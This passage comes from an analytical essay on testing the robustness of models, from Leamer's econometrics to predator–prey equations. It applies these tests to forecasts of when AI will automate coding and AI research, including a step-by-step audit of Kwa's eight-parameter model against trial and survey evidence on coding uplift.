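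A model with decision-makers may leave out an action they could take. In the two-player race, giving careful firms the ability to catch a rival in time and respond changed the game from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, even though the accident risk stayed the same.

### Reporting a map instead of a result

Modellers can try endless equations, so they need a way to report what they tried. Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, complained that economists fitted perhaps thousands of statistical models and published the ones they liked. Leamer wanted them to report which sets of assumptions lead to which conclusions, under the slogan "The mapping is the message". A typical table of alternative results doesn't do this, because it covers only a few isolated combinations of assumptions.

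Leamer's example was whether executions deter murder. An ordinary regression on 1950 data from 44 American states gave an estimate of 13 murders prevented per execution, with a standard error of seven. Leamer then imagined researchers with different views about crime. Each considered some variables essential and others doubtful, and could leave out the doubtful ones. The table shows the lowest and highest estimates that four of them could get from the same data. A negative number means that executions increase murders.

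| Leamer's name for the researcher | Variables considered essential | Murders prevented per execution |
|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | 0.9 to 22.6 |
| Rational maximizer | Punishment and economic conditions | 10.2 to 15.9 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | Chances of conviction and of execution | −1.9 to 28.7 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic conditions | −12.4 to 25.6 |

The first two researchers would conclude that executions deter murder however they treated the doubtful variables. The other two could find either a deterrent effect or the opposite, depending on how they treated them. The original standard error did not reflect this uncertainty, because it was calculated as if the list of variables were known to be correct.

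*What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* objects that Leamer's method is arbitrary in the same way as selective reporting, because someone still has to decide which variables are doubtful. Leamer accepts that no analysis can cover the infinite space of possible models. His method is still an improvement, because a reader who disagrees with a choice can see where it affects the results.

Leamer's approach works for small models too. The next table uses two of the formulas above to show what share of their time researchers must spend on coding if AI is to make research at least twice as fast.

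| Coding speed-up | Cobb–Douglas | Fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 100% | 100% |
| 4 times | 50% | 67% |
| 8 times | 33% | 57% |
| 16 times | 25% | 53% |

In the last column, the share never falls to 50%, however fast coding becomes. So if researchers spend 40% of their time on coding, the formulas disagree about whether faster coding could ever double the speed of research. If they spend 70%, both formulas give the same answer once coding is four times as fast.

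### Independent lies

Agreement between different models seems to be good evidence for what they agree on. Levins made the best-known case for this view, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Population biologists can't measure everything that affects a species, so all their models are partly false. Levins therefore advised them to study a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify the rest in different ways. If the models reach similar results, those results probably don't depend on the simplifications.

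Levins illustrated this with three models of how species adapt to uncertain environments. One has two distinct environments, another has a continuous range of them, and the third represents genes explicitly. In all three, uncertainty favours populations that can live in a wider range of conditions.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, replied that agreement between models proves a result only if we know that at least one of the models is true. Otherwise, the agreement may come from something the models have in common and not from the world. For example, linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth all imply that a quantity will eventually pass any given level, but only because none of these curves has a ceiling.

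Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that a model isn't simply true or false as a whole. The models being compared share a part, C, and differ in other parts, V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on. If C leads to the result R when combined with every V, and the Vs cover all the acceptable alternatives, then C alone is enough for R. If the Vs cover only some of the alternatives, confidence in that conclusion should depend on how widely they range. Agreement between the models can't show that C is true.

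Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, developed this answer with a model of predators and prey:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

V is the number of prey, P is the number of predators, r is the growth rate of the prey and m is the death rate of the predators. The constant a describes how well predators catch prey, and b describes how well they turn caught prey into offspring. Over time, the populations average m/(ab) prey and r/a predators. A pesticide that harms both species lowers r and raises m, so the average number of prey rises and the average number of predators falls.

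Adding a food limit to the model tests how robust this result is. With r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the original model's populations average 10 prey and 10 predators. A pesticide that changes r to 0.8 and m to 0.7 shifts the averages to 14 prey and 8 predators. If food limits the prey to 50, the averages are 10 prey and 8 predators without the pesticide, and 14 prey and 5.8 predators with it. The pesticide still favours the prey, but the food limit removes the endless cycles that the original equations produce, so the pesticide's effect is more robust than the cycles.

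Weisberg argues that this kind of analysis establishes that if predators and prey control each other's numbers in this way, and nothing interferes, a general pesticide will favour the prey. Confidence in that conditional claim comes from earlier evidence that such equations can represent real populations, not from agreement between the models. Anyone applying the claim to a particular lake or forest also has to show that the species there control each other in this way and that no other cause overrides the effect.

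Economists face the same problem. In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) sort a model's assumptions by purpose. Substantial assumptions describe the mechanism the modeller cares about. Galilean assumptions remove other real causes so that the mechanism is easier to see. Tractability assumptions only make the mathematics manageable. A result that depends on a tractability assumption is suspect, because nobody had a reason to believe that assumption.

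Their example is Paul Krugman's model of why industry clusters in one region. For convenience, Krugman assumed that a fraction of the goods melts away in transit, like an iceberg. Later economists replaced this with ordinary transport costs and also changed the equation for what consumers want, but industry still clustered under similar conditions. However, when the model includes a cost for transporting farm goods, industry may stay spread out if that cost is high. Kuorikoski and colleagues see this as the discovery of another relevant cause rather than a failure of the mechanism.

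Kuorikoski and colleagues also say that a convenient assumption and its replacement should count as independent when a modeller has no positive reason to think that if one leads to a certain error, the other will too. That can be hard to judge. They cite a case in which many evolutionary models agreed that natural selection can't act on groups. According to the philosopher William Wimsatt, the models agreed because they all shared a hidden assumption. *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2012) responds to critics who argue that models are rarely independent enough for the method to work.

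Orzack and Sober's objection therefore applies to anyone who treats agreement between models as proof that something will happen. The replies defend a narrower use of agreement, showing that a result comes from the mechanism and not from the mathematics around it. This helps most when people already have good reason to believe in the mechanism, but people often disagree about the mechanism in models of AI takeoff.

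### Three methods for dating automated coding

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project made three estimates of when the automated coder would arrive, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. The forecasters were surprised that the three dates were so similar, and took this as a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts were robust.

Each method estimates how capable an AI system has to be to count as an automated coder. Two extend the trends in time horizons and coding uplift. The revenue method relies on the leading AI company's revenue having grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters guess what the company's revenue will be when it first has an automated coder, then work out the matching capability. The rest of the model turns each estimate into a date.

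The methods use different data. Time horizons come from METR's tests, revenue from the business of AI companies, and uplift partly from surveys of their staff. If METR has misjudged how long its tasks take people, the revenue data won't be affected. The thresholds are also separate guesses, so the three dates could easily have been far apart. If each method had an independent error of about three years, the dates would fall within a year of each other only about 3% of the time. Their agreement is therefore evidence against large errors that affect only one method.

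Agreement between the three methods is not evidence against errors that affect all of them. The same forecasters chose the inputs for every method, and every method uses the same forecast of effective compute and most of the same equations. One of the forecasters notes that the data behind that forecast dated from the previous December and might miss unusually fast progress in 2026.

Suppose the three methods put an automated coder 30, 33 and 36 points away on the Epoch index. At the current rate of 15 points a year, it would arrive in 2, 2.2 or 2.4 years. If a shortage of chips cut the rate to 7.5 points, it would arrive in 4, 4.4 or 4.8 years. The methods would still agree to within a year, but on a date about twice as far away.

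More generally, suppose each of the three methods has its own error of about six months, and all three share an error of about three years. The three dates will typically span only ten months, but their average will typically be wrong by three years. Leamer makes a similar point about volunteers who measure the width of a coin with rulers. Using four times as many volunteers halves the random error, but at some point it makes more sense to get a micrometer.

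A commenter on the forecast objected that a speed-up of human coders, however large, doesn't show that AI can work without them. If people remain essential for a small part of the work, uplift and revenue could both keep rising for years without an automated coder. The same error would then make two of the three methods give dates that are too early.

The agreement may also come from how the forecasters chose their inputs. They acknowledge that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen what a simplified uplift model implied before setting the inputs for that method. Several inputs leave room for such a bias. For example, Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expect a slowdown and use a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year. At that rate,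 each further tenfold increase takes 1.2 to 1.4 years instead of one. The adjustment is reasonable, but a different one would have changed the forecast date.

The forecasters also disagree about how much the agreement shows. Kokotajlo described the three answers as independent and became slightly more confident. Kokotajlo also counted the pace of events relative to the *AI 2027* scenario as another method, which gives a date between mid-2027 and early 2028. But this method stretches the scenario's timeline, so it depends on what the same forecasters believed in 2025. Lifland, who had been glad of a similar adjustment to the previous model, moved the forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes in this one. Another forecaster thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% probability of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

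Lifland's caution seems better founded, since a mistake in the shared equations would not show up as disagreement between the methods. In a stronger test, people outside the group would each choose the inputs for one method without seeing the others' answers. Running all three methods with several forecasts of effective compute would then show how much each date depends on the part the methods share.

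### What a claim of robustness should include

"Our result is robust" tells a reader very little without four pieces of information:

- Which assumptions the modeller changed, and whether they changed together or one at a time. Changes to numbers and changes to equations, variables or actions need separate entries.
- How far each assumption moved, and why the modeller stopped there. A range based on measurements deserves more weight than one that runs 20% either side of a guess.
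- What every version had in common. For the dates of automated coding, this includes the people who chose the inputs.
- Where the result failed. If it never failed, the modeller should keep widening the ranges and changing the equations until it does, or explain why no plausible change could overturn it.

In the formula for research speed, for example, research becomes at least twice as fast if AI makes coding at least four times as fast and coding takes up at least two thirds of researchers' time. This holds for every elasticity of substitution between code and other work, because it holds even in the least favourable case, fixed proportions. But every version assumes that researchers can divide their time as they like and that AI doesn't slow down the rest of their work. The claim fails if AI slows that other work by much. If checking AI-written code made the other work take 20% longer,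 a fourfold speed-up of coding that takes two thirds of the time would make research only about 1.8 times as fast.

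## A full audit of one forecasting model

Thomas Kwa's eight-parameter model, which METR published in February 2026, is small enough to take through all seven steps of the audit in order.

### What the model is supposed to show

Kwa claims that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Kwa also claims that "any reasonable timelines model" will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

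The model tracks only the share of research tasks that AI has automated, so the second claim needs an extra assumption about what share counts as having superhuman researchers. With every input at the middle of its range, the equations below put the share at 90% in early 2029, 99% in early 2033 and 99.9% in mid-2037. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and doesn't put much weight on the exact dates, although the "before 2036" claim depends on them.

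### Equations and inputs

The model has two equations:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α C^ζ S^(1−β)

f = 1/(1 + (E/CS)^v)

The first is the research equation from the takeoff models. S is software efficiency, C is computing power, and their product CS is effective compute. L is the number of human researchers, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each task gets L/(1 − f) people. This is like having twice the staff at f = 50% and 100 times the staff at 99%. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and computing power, and β sets how fast software gets harder to improve.

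In the second equation, E is the effective compute at which AI automates half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Kwa works with 1/v. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 times as much effective compute if 1/v is 1.5, and 67 times as much if it is 4.2.

| Input | Value or range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5 times a year | Guess, with no range |
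| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 | Guess; David Rein, whom Kwa consulted, prefers 2.1 to 4.2 |
| f in January 2026 | 25% to 50% | Guess |
| Labour's share, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 | Guess |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 | Guess |
| β | 0.3 to 1 | Guess |
| L | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year | Assumed |
| C | Grows 2.6 times a year until 2029; yearly growth then falls from 2 times in 2030 to 1.25 times in 2058 | Close to Epoch AI's estimates at first, then to the AI Futures Model |

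Kwa calls these values "basically educated guesses", taken from other models and from asking around.

Several of the assumptions are deliberately conservative. In the model, AI never automates the last few tasks, and doing more of the automated tasks can't make up for the ones that still need people. Kwa also left out faster-than-exponential growth in capability. But the model lets computing power replace labour somewhat more easily than the AI Futures Model does, which Kwa acknowledges brings the date forward.

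The second equation guarantees that f approaches 100% without reaching it, so the model can't be evidence that some research will always need people. Kwa also writes that the model rules out faster-than-exponential growth unless the inputs grow that way. This turns out to depend on the parameter ranges as well as the equations. When f is close to 1, 1/(1 − f) is close to (CS/E)^v. With staff and computing power fixed, the first equation then becomes

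dS/dt = kS^(1+αv−β)

This is the power law with p = 1 + αv − β, which has a singularity if αv is larger than β. In Kwa's ranges, αv is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so p never exceeds 0.93. If α were 0.5, the fastest automation and the lowest β would give a p of 1.03. Even within Kwa's ranges, growth can speed up for a few years while staff and computing power grow at a steady rate.

### What drives the date

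The second equation is easier to use in the form

f/(1 − f) = (CS/E)^v

Going from 50% to 99% automation raises the left-hand side from 1 to 99, so effective compute has to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v). The table shows how long that takes if effective compute grows 13-fold a year (2.6-fold from computing power multiplied by 5-fold from software) and automation doesn't speed up research at all.

| 1/v | Growth needed from 50% to 99% | Years from 50% | Years from 25% |
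|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 1,000 times | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 2.85 | about 490,000 times | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| 4.2 | about 240 million times | 7.5 | 9.3 |

Counting from January 2026, the slowest of these cases reaches 99% in spring 2035, so extending the 13-fold trend gives a date before 2036 for every 1/v and starting level that Kwa allows.

The full model allows later dates more easily, because growth in computing power slows after 2029 and software gets harder to improve. Automation counters both effects by raising research output. With every input set to the middle of its range, and computing power doubling during 2029, the equations reach 99% in early 2033, close to Kwa's median. If f stays at its starting level in the first equation, so that further automation doesn't help research, they reach 99% in late 2033. The feedback loop brings a seven-year forecast forward by only about nine months.

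Research output shows the same pattern. In the mid-range run, it reaches about 590 times its 2026 level by the start of 2035, within the range of 300 to 3,000 times that Kwa reports. Computing power accounts for a factor of 112, automation for a factor of 3 and extra staff for a factor of 1.75. Most of the forecast comes from the assumption that companies will keep buying chips at close to the current rate.

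### Testing the 2036 claim

Kwa plotted the median date against each parameter while drawing the others at random. This shows which parameters matter most, though unlike Sobol indices it doesn't measure interactions. Higher values of β and 1/v delay the date most, and the other parameters have modest effects. The median moves into 2036 once 1/v passes 3.6. With β at 0.9, the median is 2034.

Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 would require both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. But slow automation alone is enough. With 1/v at 4.2 and the other parameters mid-range, the date is about 2038. If Kwa's distribution for 1/v peaks in the middle, about 10% of draws are above 3.6, or 16% with Rein's range. The 2036 claim isn't built into the full model, since it fails for values that Kwa allows. Whether it holds depends on 1/v and β, which makes them deciding parameters.

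At least one other modeller is less confident than Kwa. The AI Futures Model gave a probability of nearly 90% of an automated coder arriving by January 2035, and one forecaster at the AI Futures Project lowered that to 80%. Both forecasts assume that nobody slows AI down, and an automated coder is an easier milestone than a superhuman researcher. Some of the remaining 20% may reflect the possibility of a technical wall, which Kwa's claim excludes.

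The growth rate of software efficiency also needs testing. Kwa calls the measurement of algorithmic progress a key uncertainty but gives no range for the fivefold rate, while Cunningham and colleagues found published estimates ranging from 1.5 to 10 times a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the recent tenfold yearly growth in horizons, predicts a return to a slower pace once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending.

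In the next table, one assumption changes at a time and the others stay mid-range. Each alternative automation curve has the same level and slope as Kwa's in January 2026, so data from that month couldn't distinguish between them.

| Change | When automation reaches 99% |
|---|---|
| None | early 2033 |
| Software efficiency starts at 3 times a year | mid-2033 |
| Software efficiency starts at 1.5 times a year | mid-2034 |
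| Computing power grows 1.6 times a year and staff 10% a year from the start | late 2037 |
| Automation follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 105% | mid-2030 |
| Automation follows a cumulative normal curve | mid-2031 |
| Automation follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 95% | never |

The starting speed of software progress matters little, because after a few years the speed depends mostly on β and on how fast staff and computing power grow.

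Slower growth in the inputs has a much larger effect. In the fourth row, effective compute is still roughly tripling every year by the mid-2030s, and few people would call that a wall. Kwa describes a wall as slower growth in computing power and staff from about 2030, with no new architectures and nothing new worth spending on. But growth in both inputs already slows after 2029 in the model. Without a numerical threshold, people could use the exception to excuse almost any late date. Kwa could, for instance, define a wall as effective compute growing less than threefold a year.

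The AI Futures Model uses an automation ceiling of 105% so that AI can automate all coding at a finite level of capability. A ceiling of 95% might apply if companies kept people in charge of one research task in twenty. That ceiling would rule out 99% automation, although the remaining researchers could still do the work of up to 20 times as many people. The shape of the automation curve therefore matters more than any number in the model, and Kwa chose the logistic mainly for its simplicity. The other justification for the logistic is that each further gain in capability should automate a constant fraction of the remaining work, which may be wrong if the last tasks are the hardest.

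Changing several inputs together widens the range of dates further. With 1/v at 3.6 and β at 0.9, the date is about 2038. The fastest combination of values in Kwa's ranges reaches 99% before the end of 2027, and the slowest in the mid-2040s. These extremes are rare in Kwa's simulation because it draws most of the parameters independently. But research problems that are hard to automate may also be the ones where software progress has diminishing returns. In that case, 1/v and β would tend to be high together, and late dates would be more common than in the simulation.

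### How much AI speeds up coding now

The starting level of f is the easiest input to check. In the model, AI multiplies research labour by 1/(1 − f), so an uplift of 2 means f is 50%. Most studies measure coding rather than all of research, so the conversion is rough.

Randomised trials give the lowest figures. In METR's first trial, from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR (2026) then ran a second trial with 57 developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each of more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero.

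METR thinks these later figures are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back tasks for the same reason, and one wrote that they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Surveys give higher figures. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording, while the median for speed was 3 times. Value is closer than speed to the quantity in the model, since people also use AI for quick tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew developers in the first trial had overestimated the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points.

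The productivity multiplier reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a median for some of the heaviest users of its coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a poll of 130 people. METR (2026) found that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests having a third party survey or interview the staff instead.

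Two other methods avoid asking people how productive they feel. METR (2026) had a language model read records of coding sessions and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. For seven METR staff, the estimated time savings factor ranged from 1.5 to 13. These figures are best treated as a rough upper limit, again because people give AI work they wouldn't otherwise have done.

Kwa's July note for METR applied the Cobb–Douglas formula to coding, using Anthropic's report that each contributor was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. With coding taking half of researchers' time, the formula gives an uplift of about 2.8. This estimate hardly depends on how well code can replace other work, because the eightfold figure measures output, not speed. If code replaces other work poorly, researchers spend less time coding, so coding must have sped up more than eightfold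 to produce that much code. The estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities of substitution from 0.5 to 2.

The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is still worth as much as before. If AI writes nearly twice as many lines for the same function, the uplift falls to about 2. Kwa settled on 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

The table puts these figures into the model, with the other inputs mid-range.

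| Evidence | Uplift | Implied f | When automation reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's second trial, new recruits | 1.04 | 4% | 2038 |
| METR's second trial, returning developers | 1.22 | 18% | 2035 |
| METR's survey, March 2026 | 2 | 50% | 2032 |
| Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code, spring 2026 | 2.5 | 60% | 2032 |
| Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | 4 | 75% | 2030 |

The first row is too pessimistic as a description of AI companies, because open-source developers in 2025 had weaker tools and the most enthusiastic users stayed out of the trial. The last row relies on the kind of self-report that has proved unreliable. Kwa's range of 1.33 to 2 was reasonable for January 2026, but the evidence better supported a wider one.

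### How quickly capability turns into automation

Estimating v requires the same measurement at two dates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how its coding agents perform on the company's own research tasks, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. Between March and October 2026, the agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

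If these success rates moved in step with f, and effective compute grew 13-fold a year, 1/v would be about 1.4 for the shorter tasks and 1.2 for the longer ones, both below Kwa's minimum of 1.5. If the logarithm of effective compute grew twice as fast, the values would be 2.9 and 2.3, well inside Kwa's range. The date would be the same in both cases, because it depends on v multiplied by the growth rate of that logarithm. If the odds f/(1 − f) kept rising as fast as the odds of success did at OpenAI, automation would go from 37.5% in January 2026 to 99% during 2028.

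But the success rate on tasks that researchers give to agents isn't the share of all research that AI can do, because researchers can choose tasks that suit the agents. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so the overall rate can rise because the mix of tasks has changed.

METR's survey gives a second estimate of 1/v. Respondents put their uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, which implies a 1/v of about 2.1 at 13-fold growth. They expected an uplift of only 2.5 in March 2027, which would imply a 1/v of 6.3. The available evidence is therefore compatible with values of 1/v both below and above the range Kwa used.

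### Backtests and later data

Kwa was right to doubt that anyone could backtest the feedback loop, because its effects before 2025 were too small to measure. But the automation curve can be extended a short way into the past. With mid-range inputs, it gives an uplift of 1.3 in March 2025, the same as the survey median for that month. This is weak support, since respondents were recalling the previous year. The trial from the same period found a slowdown, which the equation can't produce because f is never negative.

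The months since February provide a better test. In the mid-range run, growth in effective compute slows slightly, from 13-fold to about 11-fold a year by October 2026. By contrast, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the benchmark scores behind this estimate were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

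The comparison isn't exact, because Kwa's starting rate may already include some of the acceleration. But it suggests that the model has been too slow in its first year, as expected from its conservative assumptions. One possible cause is a low value of α. In October 2026 of the mid-range run, AI has the same effect as multiplying research labour by 2.2, but this makes software progress only 18% faster than it would be without AI.

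OpenAI could test the automation curve by repeating its measurement in October 2027 on the same mix of tasks. With 13-fold growth, Kwa's range for 1/v implies that success on the two-to-four-hour tasks would rise from 46% to between 61% and 82%. METR wants to survey the same workers again, which would show whether their forecast of 2.5 was right.

Without relying on self-reports, Epoch AI estimates how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to reproduce each change to OpenAI's public Codex repository. On a small but growing share of working days, a contributor now produces more than 24 hours' worth of work by this estimate. None of these measurements would reveal a 95% ceiling on automation, which will be hard to detect until automation gets close to it.

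### A model report

A modeller could publish the result in the following form, with the same entries for any other model.

| Entry | Kwa's model |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | AI automates 99% of AI research tasks in about 2033 |
| Conditions | Computing power grows 2.6 times a year until 2029 and nearly doubles each year after that; 1/v is near 2.9 and β near 0.65; automation has no ceiling below 99% |
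| Fixed by the equations | Automation never reaches 100%, and AI never slows research down |
| Excluded by the ranges | A software singularity, which would require αv to be larger than β |
| Deciding parameters for "before 2036" | 1/v, β and the growth of computing power |
| Where "before 2036" fails | 1/v above about 3.6, or computing power growing only 1.6 times a year and staff 10% a year, with other inputs mid-range; any ceiling below 99% |
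| All inputs varied together | 2027 to the mid-2040s |
| Evidence for the starting level | Uplift between 1.04 and 4, from trials, surveys and code output |
| Evidence for 1/v | Roughly 1.2 to 2.1 from changes already reported and 6.3 from a survey forecast, if effective compute grows 13-fold a year |
| Next test | OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2027, which should be 61% to 82% |
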